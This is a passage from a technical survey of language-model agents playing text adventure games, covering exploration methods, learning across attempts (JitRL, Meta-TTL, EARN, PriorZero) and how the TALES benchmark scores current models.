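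Gao and colleagues trained models on recorded runs from TextWorld and ScienceWorld. They scored the facts in each predicted reply, and separately scored the notes against the true facts needed to produce that reply. These are the TextWorld results for a model with 4 billion parameters, as F1 scores:

| Design | Reply, 1 step ahead | Reply, 5 steps | Reply, 9 steps | Notes, 1 step | Notes, 5 steps | Notes, 9 steps |
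|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.51 | – | – | – |
| Notes and history | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Notes only | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The designs perform similarly one step ahead. Nine steps ahead, the notes-only model predicts the game's replies best. Its notes score 98% higher than those of the model that could also read the transcript, though they are still poor, at 0.21. A larger model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.25 at nine steps in TextWorld and 0.50 in ScienceWorld.

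The results support making a model rely on its notes if it will plan far ahead, because a simulated future has no real transcript to consult. However, the model then can't recover anything the notes leave out. Gao and colleagues tested only prediction, so it is still unknown whether better notes would help a model win more games.

### What winning a game shows about a world model

The agents in *TALES* resemble the history-only design. They reread the transcript before every command and can work out whatever they need from it. A win therefore shows that the agent recovered the right facts when it needed them, but not that the model maintains a map or an inventory between turns.

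Winning doesn't always require much prediction, since an agent following a remembered walkthrough only has to know which step comes next. Evidence of a world model is stronger where the walkthrough stops helping. For example, GPT-6 Astra returned to its plan after a death or another surprise. It also predicted an effect it had not yet seen when it suggested that a red hat might fool the cockerel in Break-In. The perfect or near-perfect scores on TextWorld's cooking games are also good evidence of tracking, though in a small world, because an agent can't reliably finish those recipes if it loses track of which ingredients it has already cut or cooked.

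A low score is just as hard to interpret, because an agent may know where it is, what it holds and what each familiar command would do, and still not know how to solve the current puzzle.

Scores can't distinguish these cases, but TextWorld records the true facts of the game, so an experimenter could test agents' beliefs more directly. The experimenter could pause a run at random points, ask a copy of the agent to list its possessions, the exits it knows and the result of its next command, and compare the answers with the true state. This would show whether wrong beliefs come before wasted commands and dead states. If agents often fail while their answers are correct, better memory won't help them much. The copy's answers should stay out of the original agent's transcript, because the questions might prompt it to think about things it would otherwise have overlooked.

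## Exploring, getting stuck and learning from failure

An agent can have correct information about its location and inventory and still have no clear next step. It then has to explore, using commands on places and objects that may turn out to be useless. Many agents explore badly and repeat themselves. Several methods from 2026 are meant to fix this by letting an agent learn from its earlier attempts at the same game.

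### The lantern and the cellar

The opening of Zork I contains most of what makes exploration hard. The player enters a white house through the kitchen and finds a lantern in the living room. A trapdoor under the rug leads to a dark cellar and, beyond it, to most of the game. A player who stays in the dark will probably be eaten by a grue. The trapdoor shuts overhead, so a player who left the lantern upstairs has little chance of going back for it.

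A short route from the kitchen through the trapdoor is "west", "take lantern", "move rug", "open trapdoor", "down". Only the last command earns points. An agent that picked at random from ten sensible commands at each turn would type these five in a row about once in 100,000 tries.

The cellar is also a bottleneck, a place that the player can get past only with something from earlier in the game. The game awards 25 points for going down with or without the lantern, so an agent that learns only from points will count a descent without it as a success. When the agent dies a few commands later, it has to trace the death back to the lantern it ignored one floor up.

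A language model has an advantage in Zork I because its training data includes text about lanterns and grues, but this doesn't help with an unfamiliar bottleneck, such as a crank that turns a distant room.

Exploring can also do damage, so an agent in a game with dead states can't simply try everything. In the lighthouse game, the natural way to find out what a match does is to strike it, but that wastes the only one.

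Each exploratory command uses up part of the agent's step budget. Even without exploration, the walkthrough for Zork I takes more than 300 commands. An agent that tries three useless commands for every useful one gets only 25 useful commands out of 100. Length isn't the only obstacle, because seven of the 54 Jericho games in *TALES* can be finished within 50 commands, and Cui and colleagues found that even the best models don't finish them consistently.

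### Rewarding an agent for finding something new

When a game gives few points, an experimenter can add some. A count-based bonus pays the agent for reaching situations it has rarely seen. A common form is

bonus = β / √n,

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the present situation and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the Lamp Room is worth 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The agent trains on the sum of the bonus and the game's own points, so finding a new room is worthwhile even if the game gives nothing for it.

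Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018), in *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, also tried an exploration bonus that resets with every attempt. The agent gets a fixed bonus the first time it sees a room in that attempt and nothing for coming back, which discourages walking back and forth between two rooms. The bonus doesn't shrink over the course of training. In tests on TextWorld's *Coin Collector*, the agent also did well on harder mazes that it hadn't trained on.

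*Coin Collector* suits this method because finding new rooms is the whole task. In a richer game, an agent could easily produce new situations without making progress, for example by dropping its possessions in different combinations to get a slightly different room description each time. Counting also fails if the game varies its wording, because the same room then looks new each time the description changes. The 2015 fantasy game, for instance, had up to 100 descriptions per room.

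### Going back to a promising place

An agent that has found the cellar once still has to get there again before it can explore any further. If it has a 90% chance of choosing correctly at each of ten steps, it arrives only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Go-Explore, a family of algorithms first known for its results on Atari video games, removes this problem by keeping an archive of places worth returning to:

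```
archive = the starting state

repeat:
    choose a promising state from the archive
    return to that state
    explore from there for a number of commands
    add interesting new states to the archive
```

In Zork I, the archive might contain a saved state in which the player stands over the open trapdoor with the lantern lit. Every new search could begin there, so the agent would never have to find the lantern again.

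*How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) applies a related idea. Its agent builds a knowledge graph as it plays, and takes a long period without improvement to mean it has hit a bottleneck. It then goes back through the states that led to its best score and trains a new policy (a way of choosing commands) from there. The complete player chains these policies together, each handling one stretch of the game. It was the first learning agent to get past the grue in Zork I.

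Choosing which states to keep is the difficult part. The original Go-Explore used rules written by hand for each problem. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses a language model to choose which states look promising, which commands to try there and which discoveries to keep. A model can rank finding a lantern above finding another empty room, which is hard to express as a general rule. In the paper's tests, the method did better than classic reinforcement learning and graph search, and it succeeded on tasks where Reflexion, which gives an agent written notes on its past failures, failed completely. Part of its TextWorld score may come from the command forms and rules in its prompt, which also raised Qwen3-8B's score in the prompt test described earlier.

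All these methods need a way to return to an earlier point in the game. The simplest is to save the game and reload it. An agent can also retype the same commands from the start, but that works reliably only if the game's random events are the same each time, and the fights in Zork I normally vary. A count-based bonus needs no saved games, but an agent has to play many times to learn from it.

Reloading makes scores hard to compare. An agent that returns to the trapdoor 500 times and reports its best result has had many more chances to score well than one that plays a single run of 100 commands.

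### Detecting repeated failures

Language models that play through once, with no bonuses and no saved states, often stop exploring. Cui and colleagues measure part of this problem automatically. They define Rule Learning as the ability to work out from the game's replies which commands work and how the world behaves. An agent fails at this when it keeps repeating a command the game has already rejected.

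Their program reads each transcript twice. It first looks for commands that the agent kept repeating even though they produced the same error each time, then for longer cycles of commands that the agent repeats exactly. If the lighthouse agent kept typing "open locker" while the locker stayed locked, the first check would catch it. If it walked north, south, north, south until the budget ran out, the second check would catch it, even though the game accepted every command.

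The program counts only exact repeats. An agent that types "open locker", "open steel locker" and "pull locker open" may be sensibly searching for words the parser accepts, so the program ignores these attempts. This means it also misses an agent that rephrases a hopeless idea for 30 turns.

Cui and colleagues don't try to detect bad strategy in the same way. A command that achieves nothing may be wasted or may be a reasonable experiment, depending on what the agent already knew, and nobody can inspect everything a model learned in training.

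Lower-ranked models tend to make more errors, counting both repeated failures and the Situated Awareness errors from the previous section, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The ten best models average between 4.4 and 9.5 errors per game, and the median over all configurations is 32. A few weak models average more than 100 errors in runs of at most 100 commands, so the program must count some commands more than once.

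A model with a low error count can still play badly, because it can avoid repeating itself by trying a different useless command every time. Llama 4 Maverick averages 11.6 errors per game, fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.4, but its overall score is 15.5 against Sonnet's 50.4.

### Loops with and without extended thinking

Half of all Jericho runs contain a loop, and this share hardly changes when a model reasons at length before each command. Cui and colleagues compared the two groups of models described in the section on parsers, one that answered directly and one that reasoned first. Each model played every game five times.

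| Measure | Direct answers | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a repeated cycle of commands | 52.4% | 51.2% |
| Average score | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| Runs that finished the game | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| Runs that scored in the last 25 commands | 19.5% | 33.6% |
| Game replies in the last 25 commands that were new | 37.9% | 52.8% |
| First-time commands that led to something new | 65.8% | 76.5% |

The groups differ most near the end of a run, when an agent has usually tried the obvious commands and has to think of something else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered directly, reached 40 points in Zork I by its 71st command, then spent the last 30 or so commands revisiting rooms and repeating actions that hadn't worked. The models with extended thinking kept finding new text for longer and were more likely to score late, although about two-thirds of their runs still gained no points in the last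 25 commands.

Both groups often learn the immediate lesson from an error but not the general one. An agent may stop typing a command that failed but keep following the plan that produced it, or it may forget the lesson after the game restarts.

The comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the groups contain different models. The thinking group includes Claude Opus 4.6, for example, while the other includes the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a cleaner test, since Cui and colleagues ran it with and without reasoning. With reasoning, it made fewer errors across the full suite (11.2 per game, compared with 15.7) but didn't score higher on Jericho (12.5 with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, compared with 13.0 without any).

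More reasoning may improve results. o3 scored 14.2 on Jericho at low effort, 15.7 at medium and 16.1 at high, and its errors across the suite fell from 12.0 to 8.7 per game. But the gain from low to high effort was about two points, far less than the gap between the two groups.

### Which models gain from more commands

A stuck agent given more steps mostly uses them to repeat itself. Cui and colleagues tested this on Zork I with runs of 1,000 commands. With 100 commands, o3 scored 13.3% of the points, and with 1,000 it scored 20.9%, a gain of about 27 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15.3%, mentioned earlier, came from the same experiment.

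The seven-model test from the previous section gave each model 300 commands instead of 100. Some of the strongest gained up to 16.4% on Jericho, but there was little to gain in the other frameworks, where most models had either finished or got stuck by the 100th command. Most Jericho runs had also stalled by that point. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which was still finding new situations when its commands ran out.

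Because running every model for 300 commands is expensive, Cui and colleagues tried to predict the models' gains on Jericho from their behaviour in the four easier frameworks. Measures of how progress changes over a run, such as whether an agent is still advancing late on, ranked the models in nearly the same order as their gains, with a rank correlation of up to 0.93. Repeated failures predicted smaller gains, with the correlation of −0.82 mentioned in the previous section. A model that keeps typing a rejected command in a simple kitchen game is unlikely to use 200 extra commands well in a long adventure.

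Each model had only one run per game. With seven models, a single predictor needs a rank correlation of about 0.79 in magnitude to pass the usual 5% significance test, so −0.82 only just passes. The 0.93 is the highest correlation among several measures, and picking the highest tends to exaggerate a relationship. The measures are a reasonable way to choose which models to run for longer, but not to predict how much each will gain.

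Newer models make better use of longer runs. GPT-6 Astra, which seems to recover better from setbacks, scored 24.9% on Jericho after 100 commands and 66.9% after 500.

### Carrying lessons from one attempt to the next

A person who dies in the cellar can take the lantern on the next attempt, but a language model with no record of the last attempt may make the same mistake every time. Four methods from 2026 address this in different ways. Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning (JitRL), the method from Li and colleagues described earlier, adjusts a model's choices using stored results. *Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has one model rewrite another's instructions between attempts. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes EARN, which also stores a complete route to replay. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) retrains the language model together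 with a learned simulator of the game.

| Method | What changes between attempts | Does the agent get the valid commands? |
|---|---|---|
| JitRL | A memory of situations, commands and later rewards | Yes, and it may choose only from them |
| Meta-TTL | The playing model's instructions | Lou and colleagues mention no list |
| EARN | A memory of credits for commands, and a stored route | When the game interface supplies them; unclear for Jericho |
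| PriorZero | The weights of the simulator and of the language model | Yes, and it may choose only from them |

Of the four methods, only PriorZero changes the weights of the language model that plays. The others use stored records or the prompt instead. None of the four needs to reload a saved game, but each has to restart the game many times. The difference in supplied commands affects the scores, as explained in the section on lists of admissible commands.

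### JitRL: adjusting choices from memory

After each attempt, a separate language model reads the transcript and rates how much every command helped, which gives the agent feedback even on commands that earned no points, such as "take lantern". JitRL then adds up the ratings that followed each command, giving less weight to later ones, and stores the total, G, with the command and a short summary of the situation.

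When the agent reaches a similar situation in a later attempt, it retrieves up to ten stored records. The average G over all of them is V, the usual value of being in that situation. The average G over the records with one particular command is Q, the value of that command. The command's advantage is Q − V. JitRL scales the advantages so that the largest in size is 1 or −1, then adds each one to the model's own preference for that command.

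Suppose the player is standing over the open trapdoor with an unlit lantern, and the memory contains four records with invented values:

| Command | Stored values of G | Q | Advantage (Q − V) | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn on lantern | 20, 24 | 22 | +10 | +1 |
| down | 4, 0 | 2 | −10 | −1 |

V is 12. If the scaled advantage has a weight of 1, the odds of lighting the lantern before going down rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Odds of four to one in favor of "down" would become nearly two to one in favor of lighting the lantern.

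A command with no records sometimes gets an optimistic estimate, V + α/N, where N is the number of records retrieved and α sets the size of the bonus. Like a count-based bonus, this encourages the agent to experiment more in unfamiliar situations, which have few records.

In Zork I's Loud Room, the unaided model scored "take platinum bar" (0.92) above "echo" (0.30). After the memory had recorded that "echo" quiets the room, the score for "take platinum bar" fell to 0.42 and the score for "echo" rose to 1.50. The list of valid commands already included "echo", so the agent had to learn the command's value but did not have to come up with it.

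Li and colleagues had each agent play Zork I 50 times. The table gives points out of 350:

| Method | Average over 50 attempts | Last attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 8.5 | 10 |
| Earlier transcripts in the prompt | 22.9 | 25 |
| Reflexion | 26.1 | 35 |
| EvoTest, which rewrites the prompt, memory and settings | 46.8 | 54 |
| Retraining the model's weights after each attempt | 16.2 | 10 |
| JitRL | 53.0 | 69 |

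The retrained model was Qwen3-32B, while the others used Gemini 2.5 Flash. When JitRL also used Qwen3-32B, it averaged 42.1, still far above 16.2. But Li and colleagues later found better settings for the retraining method, which then averaged 40.7, almost the same as JitRL. JitRL's main advantage is that it needs much less practice, taking 50 plays of the game compared with 3,200 for the improved retraining.

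JitRL also depends on how well the language model rates the commands. If that model attributes a death to the wrong command, the memory will steer later attempts away from a useful command.

### Meta-TTL: rewriting the player's instructions

In Meta-TTL, the player starts each attempt with no information beyond its instructions. Between attempts, a second model reads the transcripts so far and writes new instructions for the next attempt. The second model has its own instructions, which Lou and colleagues improve automatically. A language model studies a series of attempts and proposes a new version of the second model's instructions, and the method keeps it if it helps the player improve more on a set of practice games.

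To score a series of attempts, they give later ones more weight. Attempt k has weight k, so for six attempts

weighted score = (1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + 6 × s₆) / 21,

which they then divide by the game's maximum. In one series on Balances, a game about collecting and casting spells, the player scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The plain average is 16.7 and the weighted average 18.8. The same scores in reverse order would give a weighted average of only 14.5, so the measure favours a player that improves.

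That series on Balances shows how the method works. Each attempt could use up to 50 commands.

- **After attempt 1 (10 points):** The player had earned points by examining some furniture and some oats, and had found a spell, *bozbar*, that gives an animal wings. The new instructions began with the two scoring commands and suggested casting the spell on a nearby horse.
- **Attempt 2 (15 points):** The horse flew the player over a chasm to a cave containing a pair of scales, where taking the coins trapped the player inside.
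- **Attempts 3 and 4 (15 points each):** The instructions suggested adding a silver coin to the scales, which failed, and then casting a spell called *urbzig* on them, which the game rejected. The player had followed the instructions exactly, so the second model dropped the idea instead of rewording it. It concluded that *urbzig*, which makes dangerous things harmless, must be meant for a snake elsewhere.
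- **Attempt 5 (20 points):** The player replaced a bronze coin with the silver one, which balanced the scales, and then used *urbzig* to turn the snake into daffodils.
- **Attempt 6 (25 points):** The player cast *bozbar* on a tortoise, hoping to ride it. The tortoise flew away but left behind a scroll worth 5 points.

Two wrong guesses lost no points because each set of instructions began with the commands already known to score. The second model also checked whether the player had followed the instructions before deciding what caused a failure, since good advice that an agent ignores needs to be clearer, while bad advice that it follows needs to be removed.

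The table gives average scores over six attempts, with Gemini 3 Flash as the player and GPT-5 writing the instructions:

| Game | Used to improve the method? | No learning | Best other method | Meta-TTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective | Yes | 122.0 | 205.3 | 252.7 |
| Zork I | Yes | 39.8 | 48.0 | 50.3 |
| Temple | Yes | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Balances | No | 7.3 | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Library | No | 5.5 | 12.2 | 15.3 |
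| Zork III | No | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Lou and colleagues report that Meta-TTL's average score was 20% above the strongest competing method's on the games used to improve Meta-TTL and 33% above it on the others. Detective, which offers far more points per command than the other games, accounts for over 90% of the first lead. The second lead is better evidence because it comes from two games that weren't used to improve Meta-TTL. A version with the same models but unimproved instructions for the second model averaged 7.9 on those two games, against 10.6 for the full method, so the improved instructions account for much of the gain.

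That document transfers, possibly because it contains general advice, such as keeping the best verified route and testing one small change at a time. Lou and colleagues also tried GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, but its document filled up with facts about Detective, including which doors lead to instant death. Those facts are useless in Balances. When a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the instructions, GEPA's weighted score on unseen games was 0.198 and Meta-TTL's was 0.232, out of a maximum of 1.

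The document also explains how to react to parser errors such as "You can't see any such thing". The player therefore seems to type its own commands, since a player choosing from a list of valid commands would rarely see such errors.

### EARN: aiming higher, then repeating the best route

An agent that remembers past rewards can get stuck repeating the commands that earned them. For example, if an agent earns 10 points in every attempt at Zork I by getting into the house, each success strengthens its memory of the same commands, and it may never score more than 10. Sun and colleagues designed EARN to recognise this problem.

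EARN keeps a progress frontier, the highest score that the agent has reached in at least two of its last five attempts. If those attempts ended on 10, 12, 10, 15 and 12 points, the frontier is 12, because the agent has reached 15 only once and that may have been luck. The frontier never falls, even if the agent scores lower in later attempts.

For each group of five attempts, EARN takes the best one and gives credit to the commands that led up to each increase in score. If the increase takes the agent past the frontier, the i-th of L commands gets a credit of

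0.5 + 0.5 × i / L.

If the agent only reaches a familiar score, the credit is 0.02 × i / L. With a frontier of 10, the five commands from the kitchen to the cellar would earn 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. "Take lantern" gets 0.7 although the game gives no points for it. If the agent only reached the kitchen again, its last command would earn 0.02. EARN also keeps a smaller, JitRL-style credit from every attempt, including those it didn't select.

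In the last four attempts, the agent stops looking for improvements and replays its best stored route. Before each command, a program checks that the current situation matches the recorded one. If it doesn't, the model goes back to choosing commands itself. In one run of *Zork: The Undiscovered Underground*, the agent scored 12 points by replaying 22 commands. The situation then differed from the record, so the model took over and reached 22 points, equal to its previous best.

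EARN averaged 54.0 points on Zork I over the last four of 50 attempts, with Gemma 4 31B as the player and up to 50 commands per attempt. JitRL averaged 47.5 and EvoTest 41.0. Across five Jericho games and three budgets, EARN had the best or joint best average in 14 of 15 cases. Replay supplied 79% to 86% of the commands in the last four attempts, which avoided most calls to the model.

The measure favors EARN, which is scheduled to stop experimenting for the last four attempts. JitRL has no such schedule and keeps trying new commands, which lowers its final scores. With a budget of 50 attempts, JitRL matched its own best score in 5% of its final attempts, while EARN did so in all of them. The credits still affect the results, though. When Sun and colleagues removed the credits for the best attempts but kept the replay, the final average fell from 20.8 to 12.0 on *The Undiscovered Underground*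 and from 4.0 to 3.0 on Zork III. Removing replay instead had the same effect. Removing the smaller credits from every attempt lowered the score on the first game but raised it to 5.0 on Zork III.

A stored route is useful only if the game stays the same. Sun and colleagues also tested ScienceWorld tasks whose objects and layout changed between attempts, so the agent could reuse credits but often not routes. On a task about electrical conductivity, EARN averaged 87.3 over the last four of ten attempts, compared with 47.5 for JitRL. On a task about growing plants, the two scored the same.

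### PriorZero: combining a language model with a simulator

PriorZero learns a simulator of the game from experience. Before each command, it uses the simulator to run a tree search, which explores many imagined sequences of commands and focuses on those that look best. The simulator works with lists of numbers instead of text, so PriorZero can look ahead without saving and reloading the real game.

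The language model influences only the start of the search, where there is real game text for it to read. Xiong and colleagues mix its preferences with the simulator's:

P(command) = 0.5 × P(command, from the simulator) + 0.5 × P(command, from the language model).

In one example, an agent kept walking north into a closet and south out of it. The simulator still favoured north, while the language model favoured west, which led back to a hallway. Suppose the simulator gives north 60% and west 20%, and the language model gives them 10% and 80%. An equal mixture gives north 35% and west 50%, so the search mainly explores going west and the agent leaves the loop.

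The 3-billion-parameter language model also learns during training, with 200 updates after every 2,000 updates to the simulator. These updates use the simulator's estimates of how much better each command turned out than expected. Without them, the language model's advice helped at first, but progress then levelled off below the full system's. When the language model learned from the start, before the simulator's estimates were meaningful, performance on Zork I collapsed.

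Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, which uses the same kind of simulator and search without a language model, on Detective, Acorncourt, Omniquest and Zork I. In learning curves over three runs, PriorZero reached high scores much earlier on Acorncourt and Omniquest, and ended higher on Detective and Zork I. The curves show that the language model's advice speeds up learning, but they are weak evidence of how PriorZero would handle a game on the first attempt, because it has to train on each game.

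### How to read the gains

The size of a gain depends heavily on the model that plays. Without learning, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 8.5 points on Zork I in the JitRL tests, even though it was given the valid commands. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 39.8 in the Meta-TTL tests, apparently without them. That difference is about 70% as large as JitRL's lead over the agent without learning. Reflexion averaged 26.1 points in the JitRL tests and 41.5 in the Meta-TTL tests, but only 2.5 over its last four attempts in the EARN tests with Gemma 4. The number and length of attempts also differ, so scores from different papers can't be compared directly.

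The agents also did better than their scores suggest, because their runs were short. EARN's agent scored 54 points on Zork I, only 15% of the maximum, but the walkthrough earns 63 in its first 50 commands. The agent had therefore found most of the points available in a run that short. On Balances, the walkthrough earns 30 points in 50 commands, and the Meta-TTL player reached 25 by its sixth attempt.

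JitRL, Meta-TTL and EARN have shown that agents can learn an opening from their own failures, but short attempts leave open whether agents can also learn the rest of a long game. Replaying or improving a 50-command opening is much easier than keeping a 400-command route intact through random fights and a thief who steals treasures. A direct test would give the same agents several hundred commands per attempt and compare them with a fresh run by the same model.

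## How progress is scored and how far current models get

A game can score a single run by itself, but scoring a model requires further choices, such as which games to include, how much each one counts, how long a run lasts and how to allow for luck. *TALES* covers more models than the other benchmarks described here, so its choices affect much of what can be said about current models.

### How TALES builds a score

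Cui and colleagues run each model on 122 tasks, five times per task, with up to 100 commands per run. The cap stops agents from solving the easier games by trying everything. A run's score is the highest normalised score the agent reached, so an agent that collects points and then dies keeps them. The researchers average the five runs of each task, then average the 122 tasks with equal weight. Where possible, they set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. The prompt is the three-sentence one from the first section, without hints or admissible commands.

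Each framework therefore counts in proportion to its number of tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 100.0 on the 10 TextWorld games, 96.8 on the 16 in TextWorldExpress, 100.0 on the 12 in ALFWorld, 95.0 on the 30 in ScienceWorld and 22.2 on the 54 in Jericho. Its total is

The overall score is 63.9, the weighted average of five scores: 100.0 (weight 10), 96.8 (weight 16), 100.0 (weight 12), 95.0 (weight 30) and 22.2 (weight 54).

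Jericho has 44% of the weight but supplies only 15% of Claude Opus 5's points. A model with perfect scores on the other four frameworks and zero on Jericho would still get 55.7. If all five frameworks counted equally, Claude Opus 5 would score 82.8 instead of 63.9. Cui and colleagues compare this to an exam where the easier questions carry most of the marks, and they publish the score for each framework because the total depends so much on the weighting.

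The mix also affects rankings. GPT-5 has the sixth-highest Jericho score among the models that ran the whole suite but ranks thirteenth overall, mainly because it scored only 75.5 on TextWorldExpress. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout both have an overall score of 19.9, but Haiku scored three times as high on Jericho (5.4 against 1.8), while Scout scored higher on TextWorldExpress (68.4 against 54.3).

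Small differences in total score mean little. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between runs averages 4.8 points on a single Jericho game, 1.8 points on the average of all 54, and 0.8 points on the whole suite. It shrinks as more games are included because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.3 points and had only one run, so they are effectively tied.

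Repeating a run doesn't always add information. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores on the Jericho games had a standard deviation of 0.0 across five runs. This shows that the model played consistently at temperature 0, but a small change in the prompt might still have led to a different score. Scores can vary much more on ALFWorld. An agent there gets either full credit or none for a chore, so o3 at low effort had an average standard deviation of 33 points.

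### Scores after 100 commands

The table gives selected results. "Errors" is the average number per game of repeated failures and references to things that aren't there, the two kinds of mistake a program can detect.

| Model | Total | Jericho | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | TextWorldExpress | TextWorld | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (one run) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.4 |
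| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 16.9 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 5.9 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 58.7 | 15.7 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 91.9 | 100.0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 75.5 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6 | 5.6 | 61.4 | 56.7 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 32.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.9 | 5.4 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 54.3 | 35.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.9 | 1.8 | 27.0 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
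| GPT-6 Astra | – | 24.9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 20.0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Walkthrough | 81.5 | 58.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |

TextWorld and ALFWorld scores no longer separate the leading models. The ten best models lost only a few points in TextWorld, all in the level 10 cooking game. ScienceWorld barely separates them, with all ten scoring between 90 and 97.

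No model reaches 25% on Jericho, though this is an improvement on an earlier version of the paper, which said that the top agents failed to reach 15%. The last rows show that 100% is the wrong standard for these runs, since even a walkthrough reaches only 58.2% in 100 commands. Cui and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound on the best possible score, because another route might collect points faster. They don't rescale scores by the walkthrough's result because they want to keep results at 100 and 500 commands on the same scale.

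In 20 of the 54 games, following the walkthrough earns every point within 100 commands. An agent that played those 20 perfectly and scored nothing in the other 34 would score 37.0%, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 24.9%.

The two newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were not run on the easier frameworks, and their scores here come from the first 100 commands of longer runs at maximum reasoning effort. The other models ran at lower settings, so part of GPT-6 Astra's lead may come from extra reasoning. Even at maximum effort, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower after 100 commands than Claude Opus 5. The full ranking also covers companies unevenly, and its only Gemini model is the old Gemini 2.0 Flash.

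### Simon Says and error counts

*TALES* includes a game, Simon Says, that checks whether a model can play at all. The agent only has to repeat or recall commands that the game gives it. The game requires no exploration or puzzle-solving, so an agent that fails has trouble with the basic loop of reading a reply and sending one command.

Simon Says scores correlate with total scores at 0.79, partly because the total includes the nine Simon Says tasks, though they make up only about 7% of it. Simon Says scores are more useful for ruling out weak models than for picking good ones. For example, Llama 4 Scout scored 68.4 on TextWorldExpress, where nine of the sixteen games are Simon Says, but completed no ALFWorld chores.

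The error counts follow the ranking more closely, as the previous section described, but only loosely in places. Gemma 4 31B averages 132.6 errors and Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 17.1, yet Gemma's total score is 35.1 and Haiku's is 19.9. An agent loses nothing by repeating itself a hundred times in a game it could not finish anyway. Researchers can use the error count to see how an agent wastes its commands, but they still need the score to see whether the waste mattered.

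### What 500 commands add

Cui and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 500 commands on every Jericho game, with five runs each. Both models used maximum reasoning effort and had the full history of the game in their prompts. The harness blocked saving, loading, restoring and undoing, so a mistake was permanent unless the agent could repair it in play. The prompt didn't mention the limit on commands, so neither model could plan to rush for easy points near the end. GPT-6 Astra submitted commands through a tool, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them as plain text.

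| Game | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Walkthrough, 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 85.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Zork III | 100.0 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| Lost Pig | 100.0 | 91.4 | 85.7 |
| Hunter, in Darkness | 100.0 | 20.0 | 100.0 |
| Planetfall | 44.0 | 48.8 | 100.0 |
| The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy | 39.5 | 27.5 | 100.0 |
| Anchorhead | 22.0 | 17.8 | 64.0 |
| Spellbreaker | 11.7 | 11.7 | 100.0 |
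| Curses | 7.3 | 4.3 | 47.5 |
| Average of all 54 | 66.9 | 57.0 | 95.8 |

GPT-6 Astra earned every point in all five runs of 18 games, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10. Both models outscored the walkthrough that Jericho supplies for Lost Pig, which never gets past 85.7%, even with 1,000 commands.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score much higher on short games than on long ones. On the 20 games whose walkthroughs finish scoring within 100 commands, they average 98% and 81%. On the other 34, they average about 49% and 43%. Most of GPT-6 Astra's overall lead therefore comes from short games, including *Hunter, in Darkness*, *Pentari* and *Omniquest*.

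More commands would probably not close the remaining gap to the walkthrough. GPT-6 Astra trails it by 29 to 33 points at every limit from 100 to 500 commands. In 29 of the games, none of the model's five runs reached the maximum score, but the walkthrough reaches it within 500 commands in 21 of them. Those 21 games account for 76% of the total gap. There, the agent had enough commands but didn't find, or didn't remember, what to do.

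In some long games, the agent doesn't get far past the beginning. After 500 commands in Curses, GPT-6 Astra has about as many points as the walkthrough has after 100 to 200. The result in Anchorhead is similar. In Spellbreaker, the agent has fewer points after 500 commands than the walkthrough has after 50.

Other studies of the same games use different rules, which can change a score as much as switching models. For example, *Playing With AI* ends a run of Zork I when the player dies, while GPT-6 Astra often recovered from a death and kept scoring.

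### What game points miss

*TextQuests* relies mainly on checkpoints to measure progress because game points are a poor guide to how close a player is to the end. Phan and colleagues note that The Witness, a murder mystery, can have as many as 30 endings.

Some games award their points late. *9:05* gives its single reward at the end, so an agent that gets dressed, drives to work and takes one wrong turn has the same score as one that never gets out of bed. In four more Jericho games, including *Hunter, in Darkness* and *The Moonlit Tower*, the walkthrough has no points after 50 commands and all of them after 100. Claude Opus 5.5's 20% on *Hunter, in Darkness* probably means that it won one run of five, and the average doesn't show how far the other four got. Points can also stop for a while in long games. The walkthrough for *Monsters of Murdac* has 18% of the points after both 100 and 200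 commands, and 99.6% after 400.

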